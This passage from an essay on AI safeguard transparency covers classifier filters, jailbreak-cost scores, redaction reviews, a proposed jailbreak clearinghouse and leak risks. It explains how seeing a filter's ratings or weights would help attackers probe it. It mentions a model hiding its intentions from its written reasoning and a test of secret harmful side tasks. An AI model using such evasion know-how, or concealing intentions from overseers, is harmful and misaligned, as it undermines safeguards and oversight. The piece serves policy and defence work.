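| 3. Comprehensive information | Also inspect the model's internal workings and the filters themselves | Also the filter thresholds and the data used to train refusals, including collections of attack prompts |

The first level covers more than its name suggests, including the design of the filters. Charnock and colleagues put the design there because, under the European Union's code of practice, evaluators should judge whether safeguards work, which is hard to do without knowing what the safeguards are. They think developers could offer the second level today without much risk.

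A filter usually contains a classifier, a separate AI model that rates how likely a message is to be harmful. The filter blocks any message rated above a set threshold. An evaluator could report the system's overall score, the threshold, or the classifier's weights (the internal numbers that determine its ratings).

A score, such as nine hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, reveals nothing a rival couldn't measure with an ordinary account. A breakdown of which techniques failed would reveal a little more.

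Knowing that a rival's classifier has a threshold of 0.8 doesn't help a company set its own, since each classifier has its own scale. The threshold doesn't help attackers much either, because they see only whether the filter blocked a message. They would learn much more if they could also see the rating, because they would know when a failed attempt had come close. Charnock and colleagues list thresholds under both the middle and the highest level of disclosure. This may be an oversight, but the danger of revealing a threshold does depend on what else the recipient can see.

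Customers would learn more from the filter's error rates. Suppose one message in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages would block about 1,000 of them for every real attempt, and one that wrongly blocks 0.1% would block about 100. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to set a high threshold for blocking, which lets more real attempts through. If it published the share of real attempts caught and the share of harmless messages blocked, customers could see how it made this trade-off without learning how the filter works.

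The classifier's weights most need to be kept secret. If they leaked, a rival could install a copy or train a cheaper imitation. An attacker could test messages against a copy as often as necessary without the company seeing the failed attempts. Closing the attacker's account wouldn't help, so the company would have to replace the classifier.

Anthropic's practice roughly matches this order. It uses written rules about what to allow and what to block to train its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. It has published the method and how often attacks got through in its own tests, but not the classifiers themselves. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as the first version of these filters. The promise contains no figure, so customers can't check whether Anthropic has kept it.

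Government testers have seen far more. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI access to several versions of their classifiers, details of how the safeguards fit together, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' ratings. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tested a closed model with access to its internal workings.

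The public may have no reason to want these secrets kept from rivals. If SpaceXAI copied Anthropic's filters, Anthropic would lose an advantage, but Grok would help fewer people to make weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to share data for improving safeguards, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. They report that the Frontier Model Forum already has an arrangement for its members to exchange information about jailbreaks and fixes, and they want the Forum to publish how much members use it.

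The best argument on the developers' side is that companies will spend less on defences if competitors get them free. This is a serious reason to keep a filter's design private. But secrecy rewards a company for better safeguards only if customers can tell they are better, which they can't do without comparable figures. Preserving the incentive to invest is therefore also a reason to publish the scores.

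### Who may redact, and who sees the full text

Companies also hold back parts of the documents they publish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, allows it to redact or summarise what it publishes about test results and safeguards where it judges this necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the full report on a model's safeguards and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to release the model.

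California's SB 53 gives large developers more grounds for removing passages. They may do so to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Developers can sign the European code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety reports, except where national security law forbids it. They owe the public only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks. The summary may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

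The European regulator can compare the public version with the full one, while Californian readers can at least see that something is missing. An ideal rule would allow both.

None of these provisions deals specifically with safeguard scores. A developer whose model costs $58 to jailbreak could use the weakest-model argument under SB 53, claiming that publishing the figure would endanger public safety. The developer would have a harder time calling the figure a trade secret if an outside tester had measured it through the public service.

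### An outsider who read the redacted passages

Anthropic has tried letting an outsider check its redactions, in a report on sabotage published in October 2025. Sabotage here means serious harm that its models might cause by acting on their own against the company's wishes. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that this risk was very low but not negligible. The report isn't about jailbreaks, but the same kind of outside check could work for a report on safeguards.

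Anthropic gave both the full and the redacted versions to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses four criteria:

1. The amount and kind of information removed.
2. Whether the reasons Anthropic gave in public were good ones.
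3. Whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency.
4. Whether anything removed bore on METR's own disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions were small and justified on balance, and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. However, it asked Anthropic to summarise some missing information about how far Claude Opus 4 had advanced beyond an earlier model. Anthropic kept the estimates secret but added to the public report that METR had received them.

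METR's questions about the evidence were the more useful part of the review. Anthropic had first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Pressure of this kind could teach a model to leave its real intentions out of what it writes. Readers of only the public version would have had no reason to ask for details, but when METR did, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

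METR interviewed only one employee to check whether Anthropic's written answers were accurate, and it couldn't verify the company's estimates of the computing power behind its models.

The two organisations repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions. METR agreed that publishing any of the redacted passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little about the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside, and it would have given a fuller reason for redacting another. METR also published its reviews of both the first draft and the revised report, so readers can see that Anthropic's changes removed two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) did the same in May for part of another Anthropic report.

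But METR judged only passages that Anthropic had written and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR didn't assess whether those answers belonged in the public report. One answer, which METR mentioned in its own review, said that Anthropic's test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. A developer could similarly leave a bad jailbreak result out of its report from the start, so that there would be no redaction to review. A reviewer of safeguard reports would therefore need the full text and a list of every test the company had run.

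Anthropic also has a good deal of control over when such reviews happen. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the February 2026 version of the company's policy required an independent review only if a model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and if Anthropic itself considered the report "significantly redacted". In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. That is an improvement, though the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

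### A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to take more of these decisions away from developers. Gleave writes that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the large companies, finds that they listen to its reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to fix them. The two propose an independent clearinghouse that would work as follows:

1. Researchers could send it a jailbreak at any time of year, after it had checked who they were.
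2. It would grade the jailbreak by one set of criteria, which all the leading developers had helped to write. Outside specialists would check the harmful answers.
3. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the jailbreak secret for a limited period while the developers fixed it.
4. When that period ended, the researcher could publish the work under their own name and collect a reward paid for by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks people had reported for each model, how severe they were and how long each took to fix.

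Researchers would then no longer need a developer's permission to speak, as participants in current bounty programmes do. Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval and would have to include each such decision in its published totals.

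The totals per model would be useful, but readers could easily misunderstand them, because popular models attract more researchers and therefore more reports. Suppose researchers find 12 universal jailbreaks in one model after 3,000 hours of trying, and five in another after 200 hours. The first model takes 250 hours per jailbreak and the second takes 40. The Home Office had the same problem with stolen cars and divided the thefts by the number of cars on the road. Nobody counts the hours people spend trying to jailbreak a model, and those who fail have little reason to report it. Without that count, a clearinghouse couldn't rank models fairly from its reports, and a controlled test like FAR.AI's would still be necessary.

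The time to fix is a better measure because it depends less on how many people are looking for jailbreaks. But a developer could still look faster than it is. Suppose it fixes eight jailbreaks in five days each and leaves two others open for 200 days. The average for completed fixes is five days, but including the two still open raises it to 44. The clearinghouse should also publish how many jailbreaks remain open and how long the oldest has been open. It should try close variations of each jailbreak to decide for itself whether the jailbreak is fixed.

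Part of this system already exists. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It helps affected companies agree on fixes, then publishes a notice. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Princeton, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

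Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI a first step and note that it depends on developers choosing to take part. FLARE-AI gives researchers somewhere to send reports, but shared grading, rewards and published totals for each model would have to come from elsewhere.

### Dividing one result among five audiences

A hypothetical case shows how the proposals could fit together. A tester attacks one model from each of three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, using the same chemistry requests, the same judge and a limit of 40 expert hours per model. It finds a universal jailbreak for Alder's model after nine hours, one for Birch's after 26 hours, and none for Cedar's.

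The jailbreak works against Alder's safeguards on 61 of 72 requests. The filter's ratings, which Alder has let the tester see, show that most of the harmful answers fell just below the threshold. Alder changes the filter within 12 days. The jailbreak then works on three requests, but the filter also blocks 0.8% of harmless chemistry questions, up from 0.5%. The parties had agreed before the test to publish the results after 90 days, whatever they were.

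| Audience | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The three names, the hours each model took, an outline of the method, and the fact that Alder needed 12 days for a fix | Day 90 |
| Customers | Notice that Alder's filter has changed and now blocks more harmless questions, then the public results | Day 12 and day 90 |
| Regulator | All three named results, an account of what help the jailbreaks gave, and the tests of each fix | Day 1 onwards |
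| Evaluator | The attack prompts, the answers, and Alder's filter ratings and threshold | During the test |
| Rival developers | The attack prompts, so that they can test their own models, but not Alder's ratings or threshold | Day 1 |

The Forum's tiers show more to each smaller group, but in this example the audiences need different information. The rivals need the working prompts, which the public mustn't have, but they don't need Alder's score. Customers need the score and have no use for the prompts. The regulator needs to know whether Alder fixed the problem, and it needs Alder's threshold only if it wants to repeat the test.

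The arrangement reveals Alder's weakness to Birch and Cedar, because either could try the prompts on Alder's public model within minutes. Alder gets Birch's failed test in return. Waiting until day 12 to tell the rivals would protect Alder but leave the rivals' customers exposed for longer, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave would inform everyone affected at once.

If Alder had fixed nothing by day 90, publication would point attackers to an open weakness. Using the formula behind FAR.AI's ranking, and assuming Cedar's model took exactly 40 hours, an attacker who spread the effort over all three models would need about 17 expert hours on average. The published table would cut that to nine. Saving attackers eight hours is a real harm, but a small one compared with the pressure the deadline puts on Alder. The harm would be larger if Birch and Cedar were much better than Alder at catching attackers.

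The regulator can check the published table against the full record, so it would know if the tester had left out Alder's result or if Alder had persuaded the tester to call the jailbreak minor.

### Leaks, dependence and inaction

The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is to get out. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the fix, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5% with five recipients and 63% with 100. A "trusted network" of government agencies, researchers, suppliers and competitors could easily have 100 members. Customers also can't have advance warning of an unfixed weakness, because a notice to 10,000 companies would in effect be public.

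A jailbreak that leaks on day 5 loses most of its value to attackers on day 12, but a leaked classifier stays useful until the company replaces it. Far fewer people should therefore have access to classifier weights than to jailbreak prompts. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely and suggest precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and rooms where reviewers can read documents but not take them away. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. This risk is hard to avoid when producing comparable figures, because the same tester has to examine every model.

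Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and another tester, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while under the European code 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. A developer that gives testers little time can later truthfully advertise that they found nothing serious.

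Anthropic also had the right to block METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report altogether. It didn't use that right, and METR was allowed to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants to limit this power to removing confidential details. Other evaluators may have accepted a veto without being allowed to mention the review. If a company used such a veto, nobody outside would know what the evaluator had found.

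The argument for accepting some dependence on companies is that they will show more to a reviewer who can keep information confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about companies' private use of their own models. It reports that in 2026 METR assessed the strongest models in internal use at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Once most of the large companies have taken part, refusing looks bad, which gives the evaluator some bargaining power. Outside testers can also attack the public version without permission, as FAR.AI did, which would reveal a private result that overstated the safeguards' strength.

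A regulator may also receive every result and do nothing. FAR.AI offers governments its unredacted report on request, but there is no sign that any of them has acted on it. The law may also give regulators little to enforce. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own published safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that companies commit to little in these frameworks. It scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many companies promise only that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a company broke such a promise.

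Private disclosure to a regulator works better alongside public scores. If a legislator can see that one company's model took nine hours to jailbreak and another's took 26, the legislator can ask the regulator what it did about the first. If only the regulator has the figures, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated and found no cause for concern or never looked. The regulator could also publish how many serious results it received each quarter, how many fixes it asked for and how many were made, none of which would help an attacker.

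Finally, the public has to take redactions on trust. With a reviewer like METR, the public relies on somebody with less to gain than the developer, and under SB 53's five-year rule, a court or prosecutor could later read what a company removed. Safeguard scores are easier to check. If a developer publishes a cost to jailbreak but redacts the explanation, another tester can try to jailbreak the public model and compare the figures. That only works if the public model has the same safeguards as the version the developer tested, and if the developer doesn't close the tester's account.
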